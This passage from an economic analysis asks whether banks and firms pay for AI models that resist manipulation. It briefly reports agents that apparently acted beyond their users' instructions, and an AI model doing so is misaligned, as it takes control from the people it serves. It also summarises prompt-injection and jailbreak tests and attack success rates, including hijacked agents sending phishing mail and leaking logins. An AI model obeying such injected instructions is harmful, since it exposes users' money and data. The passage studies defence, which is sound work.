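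A bank would give good evidence that it acts on robustness if it rejected a more capable or cheaper model for being easier to manipulate, or signed a contract that cut the fee when attacks succeeded. Banks seldom publish such decisions. The Salesforce executive's remark about customers who preferred Anthropic is a hint of them, but it is second-hand and comes from a business partner. Because of the supervisors' rules, large banks probably at least ask about attacks before they buy.

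### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Banks have acted much more visibly as gatekeepers. In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and ASB Bank of New Zealand published a joint report on agents that shop for consumers. According to the Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story, the banks said that customers were enthusiastic about such agents, but that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Consumers feared that an agent would buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and did not know who would help them if it did. The banks pointed to agents that ask for card details and type them straight into websites, and to agents that steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They planned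 to discuss several proposals with policymakers, including disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents decide, and safeguards for customers' data.

On JPMorgan Chase's quarterly earnings call on 13 October, chief executive Jamie Dimon warned against "rogue agents" and said the bank would be selective about which outside agents it let in. Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer, added that JPMorgan was blocking some credential-sharing services through which agents can move money, and called their approach insecure. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the executives also warned customers they could be liable if an agent using their credentials did something unwanted. The bank said it was working on a safer way to support agents.

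In credential sharing, a customer gives a service her username and password, and the service logs in as her. The bank sees a valid login and can't easily tell who is behind it, and the service can do anything she could do. Banks prefer a connection they design themselves, through which the service identifies itself and receives only the data or powers the customer has approved. The bank can cut off this connection without making her change her password.

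By the following week, Citigroup and Bank of America had joined JPMorgan and the broker Charles Schwab in tightening controls on AI agents, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026). Citi said it does not let outside agents log into customers' accounts or transact directly on its digital platforms, though customers can authorise limited, read-only access through providers it has approved. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, said there should be a "human in the loop" to authorise money leaving an account, and that the bank was developing protocols to decide who is liable for payments that AI authorises.

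On 22 October, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that major American banks were detecting unauthorised outside agents operating in customers' accounts, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Customers had generally given the agents permission and a login, so the access was unauthorised only in that it broke the banks' rules. In other cases, agents had contacted call centres or had appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Bank executives called the situation horrifying. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions, and one executive said it was hard even to tell agents apart.

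The report named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks racing to contain the risk, but it did not establish that each had found an agent misbehaving in an account. EconoTimes noted the same day that Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report. Axios's sources also said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, while a spokesperson for the bank said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." Both statements can be true, because a bank can block agents before one goes rogue, and an agent that a customer has given access and that does as she asks isn't rogue, even if it breaks the bank's terms.

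According to Mills, most banks have allowed or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not act in it. They have long given budgeting apps such as Quicken the same access. Read-only access is a safeguard around the agent, which can't be tricked into making a payment if it has no ability to make one. It protects privacy less well, because an agent that also handles the customer's email would still have Willison's "lethal trifecta", and a stranger's message could get it to send out her balance and transactions.

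### Why a closed door does not reward the robust agent

These events show that banks consider agents a serious danger, but they are weaker evidence that banks will reward robustness, partly because manipulation is only one of the dangers the banks describe. Dimon's rogue agents and the agents Axios described as exceeding their instructions could be examples of ordinary error. Barnum complained about shared passwords, which would be insecure even if the agent using them could not be fooled. None of these sources describes a confirmed case of an outsider manipulating a customer's agent into emptying an account.

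Banks also have a commercial motive. Many customers leave money in accounts that pay little or no interest, and banks profit by lending it out. If an agent moved $5,000 from an account that pays nothing to one that pays 4%, the customer would gain $200 a year, largely at the bank's expense. Sunil reports that banks are concerned about this. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco points to another commercial risk, that customers will open their AI agent instead of their bank's app and the bank will lose touch with them. An agent that fully resisted manipulation would pose both risks at least as much as one that was easily manipulated.

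But even if security were the banks' only motive, the main difficulty would remain, which is that a bank may not be able to tell robust agents from fragile ones. In a hypothetical example, two outside agents are equally popular with a bank's customers. Refunds and staff time cost the bank $1 a year for each customer who uses the robust agent and $19 for each customer who uses the fragile one. Letting a customer use either agent is worth $6 a year to the bank, because she calls less often and is less likely to leave. The bank would gain $5 a year per customer by admitting only the robust agent. If it can't tell which one that is, it faces an average cost of $10 per customer, which exceeds the $6 benefit, so it blocks both.

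Suppose the developer of the robust agent eliminates the remaining dollar of cost. The average falls to $9.50 and the bank still blocks both agents, so the developer has spent money on robustness and gained nothing from this bank. The developer would do better if its careless rival instead cut the fragile agent's cost from $19 to $10, because the average would then be $5.50 and the bank would let both in.

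Banks could give developers a strong incentive to make agents robust if they tested each agent under attack before admitting it. An agent that can't access accounts at the largest banks is of little use for financial chores, so its developer might spend a lot to pass. Developers would then have no incentive from the test to exceed the pass mark, unless the banks kept raising it. Some of the groundwork exists. Citi already keeps a list of approved providers for read-only data, JPMorgan is working on its safer route, and the six banks' proposal that agents disclose themselves would let a bank tell them from human customers. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) reserves the right to block "certain" outside AI tools, which would let the bank admit good tools and block bad ones. But a list of approved agents rewards robustness only if banks make it a condition of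 approval, and a bank could as easily approve agents that don't move customers' deposits elsewhere.

### Terms that leave the loss with the customer

Colliander describes how several banks have tried to settle who pays if a customer's agent causes a loss. On 27 October JPMorgan changed its terms so that a customer who gives an outside AI access to her account bears all the risks and losses, including those from actions she did not intend. On the same day Bank of America warned its customers not to give agents their login details. In November Citi made customers responsible even if the AI tool leaks their credentials or someone hacks it. PNC changed its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

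Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary says it "may" treat requests through an outside tool as the customer's, but the new section of the agreement, quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), says an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not commit to checking the agent's authority or monitoring its transactions, and the customer is liable even when the agent goes beyond what she allowed. She must also withdraw the agent's permission in good time, keep proof that she did, and show it if the bank asks. A spokesperson explained that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove she told the agent to stop and it carries on anyway.

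Regulation E helps explain the demand for proof. Under that rule, a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. If an agent counts as such a person, the customer is liable for its mistakes until she gives notice. According to Colliander, neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an agent counts. Manipulation complicates the question further, because American regulators have treated a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster tricked the customer into revealing her login. A customer whose agent obeyed a hidden instruction could therefore argue that the fraudster made the transfer, not the agent. Both Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms apply only as far as the law allows. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial lawyers expect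 agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for AI agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by agents to customers.

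If the terms survive, a bank has little financial reason to care which agent a customer uses. The customer does have a reason to care, but she is much less able than the bank to test an agent. Citi's new terms do not cover the bank's own agents, so a trick that could cost a customer money if it worked on her agent could cost Citi money if it worked on Citi's assistant. If regulators strike the terms down, banks will have to choose between vetting outside agents, which could reward the robust ones, and keeping them all out. Keeping them out is cheaper for now because few customers use agents yet.

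## Whether buyers choose and pay for robust models

Banks have strong reasons to care about manipulation, but there is little public evidence that they pay for models that resist it. More evidence is available about other firms. Pollsters have asked them about security, a payments company tracks which AI suppliers they pay, and a congressional inquiry obtained some of their internal records in 2026. Firms' purchases are better evidence than their statements, though harder to interpret, because a firm gives something up when it pays more for a robust model or turns down a more capable one, while a manager can tell a pollster that security matters without giving up anything.

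### What buyers say in surveys

Okta sells software that controls which people and programs can log in to a company's systems. For Okta's *Survey* (2026), the research company AlphaSights questioned 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026, and 69% reported that security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. When renewing their most expensive software, 98% would give some weight to controls on agents, but only 17% called such controls a significant requirement. Even if the sample were random, the true figure for that 17% could be anywhere from 11% to 23%.

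Okta's commercial interest shows mainly in the survey questions. The company promotes Cross App Access, a standard way for firms to approve and revoke an agent's connections to other software, and 95% of respondents agreed that a standard like it would make them more confident about deploying AI. They did not have to name a price for it or give anything up. Cross App Access is also a safeguard around the model, since it limits what an agent can reach and records what the agent did. Respondents worried most about data leaks (83%) and agents with too much access (80%), and less about prompt injection. Even taken at face value, these answers show more demand for safeguards that substitute for robustness than for robust models.

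Vendors have also paid for surveys of how often agents cause trouble, and the results vary widely. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reported that 65% of respondents had had an incident involving an agent in the past year. Token Security, which sells protection for agents, sponsored the survey, and The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* gives the sample as 418 IT and security professionals. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), for the vendor Zenity, put the figure at 47%. VentureBeat cites 88% from a survey of 919 people by Gravitee, another vendor. Each sponsor benefits from a high count. The surveys probably also reached different people and counted different things as incidents, because a gap of 41 percentage points is too large to be sampling error.

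VentureBeat, a technology news site, has less at stake, though it runs a conference on the same subjects. In December 2025 it asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organisations had bought and installed dedicated tools for filtering prompts and detecting abuse. 34.7% said yes, and the rest said no or could not confirm it. (A few presumably skipped the question, since 34.7% of 100 is not a whole number.) Most of those without such tools could not say whether or when they would buy any.

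The question was about a purchase, so the answers are more informative than opinions would be. But a filter is another safeguard around the model, so VentureBeat would have counted a firm as undefended if it had paid extra for a robust model and bought no filter.

VentureBeat's June 2026 survey covered 107 organisations with more than 100 employees. According to *The agent security gap*, respondents rated their satisfaction with their controls at about 4.2 out of 5, although only a third thought their defences were ahead of attackers who use AI. A clear majority planned to change tools within a year, but agent security was still a small share of their security budgets. According to *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, the respondents selected themselves and were not asked whether they would spend the money on the AI platforms' built-in tools or on specialist security firms.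 That question matters most for the argument about profitable safety, because money spent on specialists does not reward a developer for a robust model.

### Anthropic's lead and two explanations for it

Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for American businesses, publishes a monthly index of their AI purchases. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the index covers more than 85,000 firms and counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for any AI product that month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of the firms paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Some firms pay more than one provider.

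The company that talks most about safety has the most business customers in this sample, and some of them seem to pay a premium. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Ara Kharazian, the company's lead economist, estimated that by February 2026 Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time buyers in head-to-head contests with OpenAI. He considered the two companies' coding agents roughly comparable, though OpenAI's was cheaper and perhaps better on some tests. Businesses normally choose the cheaper of two similar products, so they were apparently paying for something besides ability. That could be robustness, but Kharazian guessed that Anthropic had become "cool", partly because of a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense.

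Amodei's explanation to Fortune was the company's safety research. Anthropic links safety to its legal form on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic calls this structure "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ("AI") safety and responsibility". This commitment may reassure customers, but it is not evidence that they pay more for a model that is hard to manipulate.

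A prospectus also has to appeal to investors, who would rather hear that safety costs little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was playing down how much it would sacrifice for safety and trying to sound as normal as possible. A prospectus deserves more trust than an advertisement because securities law punishes misleading statements in it. But Anthropic could sincerely believe that safety attracts customers without having measured the effect.

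The rival explanation for Anthropic's growth is that its models are good at programming. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* credits much of the growth to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the share of Ramp's firms that paid Anthropic rose from 8% to 34%. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes Claude Code's popularity in large companies to its handling of many-step work across software development. By October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Gadget Review's *Anthropic Just Beat OpenAI in Business Adoption for the First Time* reports that Anthropic led in finance, technology and professional services. Its lead in finance is consistent with both explanations, since banks have much to lose from unsafe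 models and financial firms also employ many programmers.

The summer of 2026 was a rough test of the two explanations. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered slow by the company's standards. He attributed the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use, and to customers' objections to how long it retained data from its model Fable. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), which also draws on Ramp's figures, found that firms moved easily between suppliers according to performance, price and limits on the use of their data. If robustness were the main thing keeping customers at Anthropic, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. The coding explanation fits these events better, though robustness may still have decided some sales, particularly to cautious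 firms.

### Pressure to buy cheaper models

Many firms now think they spend too much on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings of less than 10% from AI. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian noted that services offering cheap open models were among the fastest-growing suppliers in Ramp's data, and that moving from Anthropic's coding agent to OpenAI's cost a firm almost nothing.

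Despite this pressure, most spending so far still goes to expensive models. The average price of AI use in Ramp's data fell by 21% in one month in the autumn, but the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of October's spending, slightly more than the month before. Because these models cost more, they handle a smaller share of the text than their share of spending suggests. If they cost ten times as much per word as the others, they would have handled about 19% of the text.

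Customer support deserves particular attention because its chatbots talk to strangers all day. It accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could classify in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects such work to go to faster, cheaper models rather than the best ones. Firms may therefore economise most on the models that manipulators can reach most easily. That could be sensible for a chatbot that only answers questions but would be riskier for the bank's refund assistant.

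Human supervision may also reduce demand for robustness, because someone watching an agent may notice when it starts following a stranger's instructions. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' use of AI falls sharply at weekends, as does their card spending, and inferred that people still direct and supervise most of that use. But the weekly pattern shows only when people start work, not how closely they check it. It would look the same if an engineer started a coding agent on Tuesday morning and then spent three hours in meetings.

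### Popular models that are easier to hijack

If buyers cared a lot about robustness, fragile models should struggle to find users unless they had some large advantage. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the American standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Under a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

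Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That growth came before CAISI published its results, and DeepSeek's best-known model had only come out that January, so it does not show that buyers ignored the danger. CAISI's evaluation also served a political purpose. It was part of the Trump administration's AI plan, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". The choice of tests may have favored American models somewhat, but it probably does not explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

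A year later, Chinese models were still popular. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report about American companies that use these *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own servers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Airbnb used adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

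Ramp's index largely misses this use, because a download costs nothing. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer. Download counts include this use, but they give a student's experiment as much weight as a model that serves a million customers.

DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one of them could take six months, but DoorDash could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. Since it could easily stop most uses, its engineers either considered the models robust enough, gave them work in which manipulation would do little harm, or did not consider robustness at all.

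The committees attribute the adoption of Chinese models to cost, freedom to customise and performance close to the best. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, went further in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), claiming that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. His claim goes beyond the evidence, because CAISI's 2025 tests covered DeepSeek, not Qwen, and adapting a model can make it more or less robust. A manipulator would also have little to gain from Airbnb's case summaries. Price is not always the attraction either, since CAISI found an American model that did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best.

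There are small signs that sellers of cheap models expect questions about safety. DeepSeek commissioned *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) from Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, for a fee agreed in advance, and had no power to change the findings. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", so DeepSeek may have had regulators in mind as much as customers. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the company's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. The American government is also preparing to test models as a buyer. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help evaluate AI when federal agencies procure it.

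The clearest case of people accepting a fragile agent is OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that spread quickly in late January 2026. It runs on the user's computer, takes orders through messaging apps, and can read email, browse the web and run commands. Turning all of this on creates Willison's "lethal trifecta". Researchers at Cisco soon found an add-on that secretly sent users' data to an outside server. More than 100,000 people still marked the project as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of it becoming famous.

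Most of these early users were enthusiasts risking their own data, so we can learn little about firms from them. Several technology companies, reportedly including Meta, told staff to keep OpenClaw off work computers. Banks responded to outside agents in the same way, and such bans don't reward any developer for robustness. But OpenClaw lets users choose the underlying model. Its documentation at the time recommended Claude Opus 4.5, one of the more expensive models on sale, partly because it handled long texts well and resisted prompt injection better. This is a rare public example of someone giving robustness as one reason to buy a more expensive model.

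### How to measure what buyers would pay

All the market evidence is hard to interpret because the models that resist manipulation best also tend to be the most capable, and they usually cost more and come from well-known companies. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that a DeepSeek model from 2026 was still about eight months behind. A firm that pays extra for an American model may therefore be paying for its capability rather than its robustness. Another firm may choose Qwen because it can run the model on its own servers, and may accept the model's vulnerability to manipulation or never think about it.

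Economists separate such motives with a *choice experiment*. A researcher would recruit several hundred people who buy models for their firms and ask each to choose between the models in a dozen or so imaginary pairs. The models would differ in price, in the share of the firm's tasks they complete, and in their attack success rate after, say, 100 tries by skilled testers. Everything else would stay the same, including how often they refuse legitimate requests. Because the researcher would set the values at random, a model's robustness would be unrelated to its price or how well it does its job, so the researcher could estimate how much each affects buyers' choices.

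The usual analysis gives each model a score,

V = β_a × a + β_s × s + β_p × p

where a is the percentage of tasks completed, s is the attack success rate in percent, and p is the annual price in thousands of dollars. The β's measure how much buyers care about each feature. The chance that a buyer picks model 1 over model 2 is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(V₁ − V₂)))

The researcher finds the β's that best match the buyers' choices. A buyer's willingness to pay for a cut of one percentage point in the attack success rate is β_s / β_p, because a price rise of that size would exactly cancel the benefit.

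Suppose the estimates were β_s = −0.6 and β_p = −0.04. Buyers would then pay $15,000 a year for each percentage point cut from the attack success rate. They would split evenly between two equally able models if one had a 2% rate and cost $100,000 a year and the other had a 1% rate and cost $115,000. The same point was worth $30,000 in avoided losses alone to the bank with the refund assistant, so buyers would value robustness at half of what it saves a firm like the bank.

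The experiment could also test whether buyers see surrounding safeguards as a substitute for robustness. The researcher might tell half the participants that the assistant can refund up to $25 and the other half up to $500. If buyers reason as the bank should, the second group will pay much more for the robust model. People spend imaginary money freely, so participants would need a real stake. The researcher could give each of them a budget and then supply one of the models they chose.

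Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI models. A cheaper substitute would be to track spending before and after a testing body publishes attack results. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation might have allowed this, but CAISI released its findings on ability, cost and censorship on the same day, so any of these findings could have caused a fall in use.

### What buyers of connected devices will pay for security

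The nearest evidence comes from internet-connected household devices, such as cameras and smart televisions. Like models, they can have weaknesses that buyers can't see when they choose one, and several governments have considered security labels for them. In a choice experiment published in 2020, Shane Johnson of University College London and colleagues asked 3,000 people to choose between imaginary devices that differed in price, functions and label. People were more likely to pick a device with a security label than one without, but they avoided devices whose labels implied weak security. They were generally willing to pay most for extra functions, though with some labels they valued security as highly.

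Those choices were hypothetical. In 2023, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues reported a smaller study, with 180 participants, that gave people a financial reason to answer honestly. Participants were still willing to pay a significant premium for better security and privacy. The largest premium was for cloud storage that could not identify them. They placed the least value on replacing passwords with a multi-step login, mainly because it was a nuisance to use.

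These results make it plausible that firms would pay for robustness, particularly if it did not make a model more annoying to use. They apply imperfectly to firms, because a household is protecting its own privacy, while a firm's purchasing department may be spending from one budget to prevent losses in another. The researchers also gave participants a simple label they had no reason to doubt, which buyers of AI models usually lack.

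## Whether buyers can tell a robust model from a fragile one

Without a label they can trust, buyers of AI models have to judge robustness for themselves or take the developer's word for it.

### How a market can lose its best products

George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, in a paper about used cars called "The Market for 'Lemons'". The owner of a car knows whether it is a bad one (a lemon), but buyers don't, so they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. When they withdraw, the average car on sale is worse, so buyers offer even less.

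In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only the owners of cars with quality below p want to sell. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, so they are worth only 0.75p to a buyer on average. Prices above 2 also exceed the cars' average value to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

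Suppose a robust model is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $85 to supply, while a fragile one is worth $60 and costs $50. Buyers who can tell them apart will choose the robust model, because it leaves a gain of $15 for buyer and developer to share, compared with $10 for the fragile one. Buyers who can't, and who expect half of the models to be robust, will offer $80. That doesn't cover the cost of the robust model, so its developer leaves the market. Buyers then realise only fragile models remain and offer no more than $60.

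The robust model stays on sale only if buyers believe that at least 62.5% of models are robust, since at that share they would offer 60 + 40 × 0.625 = $85. Even if 70% of models were robust, buyers would offer $88, and a robust model would earn its developer $3 while a fragile one earned $38. Developers would therefore have good reason to build fragile models until the price fell below $85.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, applied the same reasoning to computer security in 2001. Buyers could not tell good protection from bad, so they would not pay more for good protection, and vendors had little reason to supply it.

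Unlike most people selling a used car, an AI developer wants the same bank's business every year and has a reputation to lose. Reputation is a good guide to abilities such as coding, which customers see every day, but a worse guide to robustness, because a fragile model behaves just like a robust one until somebody attacks it competently. The developer also differs from a car owner in knowing only the weaknesses that its testers have found.

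The robust model can stay on sale even if buyers have imperfect information. Suppose half of all models are robust, and an outside tester passes 90% of the robust ones and 30% of the fragile ones. Three-quarters of the models that pass are then robust, so a passing model is worth $90 on average, which is more than the robust model's $85 cost. If the developers of fragile models learn what the test contains and train for it until 60% of their models pass, only 60% of passing models are robust. A passing model is then worth $84 on average, which is below that cost.

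### Why robustness is hard to measure

Researchers used to test image classifiers by letting an attacker change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount and counting how often the classifier got the picture wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have made the problem harder to define, solve and measure. An attacker can write anything, so testers can't say what share of the possible attacks they have covered. "Harmful" has no exact definition, so testers often use another model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and an attack that fools the model may also fool the judge. A developer could even build the judge into its product, block every answer the judge flags, and get a perfect score. Developers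 also update their models without announcing it, so a buyer may not get the tested version.

Judging answers is less of a problem with agents, because testers can check whether an action, such as a refund, went through. Finding a good enough attacker is still hard. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst attacks. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red was succeeding against GPT-5.1 far more often than human testers did, so a model that resisted the best automated attacker of 2025 might have failed against a newer one soon after.

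An attacker's persistence changes the results as much as skill does. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a very strong attack on that model worked 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo's success rate in jailbreaking GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when its attacks ran over several turns of conversation. Comparing the 4.7% with the 4.3% would not help a buyer choose between the models, because the figures come from different tests of different kinds of manipulation.

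A fixed set of attacks also becomes a less useful test as developers learn to block them. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reported in August 2026 that a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan was no longer in use because Claude models had nearly reached the maximum score. On its replacement, which had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 tries 2.0% of the time. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, some test conditions had also changed, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. A bank therefore could not treat the 2.0% as a fixed property of the model.

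In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and changes its approach in response. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

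A bank could run its own test, but small differences are expensive to detect. Suppose attacks on the bank's refund assistant succeed 2% of the time with one model and 1% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, the bank would need about 2,300 independent attempts on each model. If a skilled tester spent ten minutes on each attempt, testing both models would take about 770 hours, or $77,000 at $100 an hour. The better model would prevent $30,000 a year in losses, and both models might be out of date in a few months. Automated attackers are much cheaper per attempt, but the bank would need to know that they were effective.

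A bank also wants to know how harmful the answers are when an attack succeeds, which the success rate doesn't measure. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, wrote 989 prompts that asked models for help with financial misconduct, then graded the harmful answers by severity. Low severity counts as one third, medium as two thirds and high as one. Under those weights, a model that gives low-severity answers 4% of the time scores 1.3% and does less harm than one that gives high-severity answers 2% of the time, which scores 2%. Their attackers succeeded more often in longer conversations and got more serious and usable answers. The full score counts an answer as less harmful if it carries a legal or ethical disclaimer, which may matter to a compliance department but won't stop a fraudster from using the answer.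 The score also relies on three AI judges, which have the weaknesses that Rando and colleagues describe.

### What the developers publish

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from 1 September 2026, shows how much a buyer can learn from a detailed one. It covers agents that write code, use tools, operate a computer through its screen and browse the web.

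On Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against the earlier Fable 5. They succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

Anthropic also used adaptive attackers to test coding and attacks from professional testers to test browsing. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when each model could reason before answering. "Filters" are Anthropic's protections against prompt injection that run outside the model. They inspect incoming material and, in the browser test, the agent's actions.

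| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with filters | 12.80% | 34.09% | 18.21% | 15.76% |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% |
| Browsing, with filters | 0% | 0.09% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking of the models changes from row to row. Opus 5 is well ahead of Fable 5.1 against the original coding attacker but well behind it against the stronger one. Sonnet 5 does best in three rows, but Fable 5.1 does better than it in coding when the filters are on. Opus 5's failure rate rose from under 3% to over 90% when Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Until then, even Anthropic could not have known how the model would do against such an attacker. The company considers this attacker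 unrealistically strong because it trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, advantages that real attackers rarely have.

Customers who buy Fable 5.1 sometimes get answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter suspects that a request is about hacking. In the coding test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself. A bank's refund assistant would probably trigger the switch much less often, so the 9.26% figure could greatly overstate the bank's risk.

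Anthropic's sales material is less detailed than its system card. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (22 September 2026) describes the new model to customers as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection." The model's *System Card* (2026) makes the weaker claim that its results are similar to or better than those of Opus 5. Without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, which is relevant to buyers worried about jailbreaks.

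Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in spring 2026. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks that reach the model through its connections to other software, and did not show results for repeated attempts. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta used a public benchmark with 97 tasks. OpenAI has since released the GPT-Red results, but its 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol can't sensibly be compared with Anthropic's 1.0% for Fable 5.1, because OpenAI counted direct injections from its own attacker, while Gray Swan, which tested Fable 5.1, counted attacks hidden in outside material and allowed 15 tries.

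A developer that publishes little may still have a robust model. PromptArmor, a security company, tests models on office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. In *FrontierBreach*, the company advertises its benchmark as the only one known to have any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in making its attacks sound powerful, just as developers do in reporting low attack success rates, but the claim suggests that Google's silence in the spring was a poor guide to how robust its later models would be.

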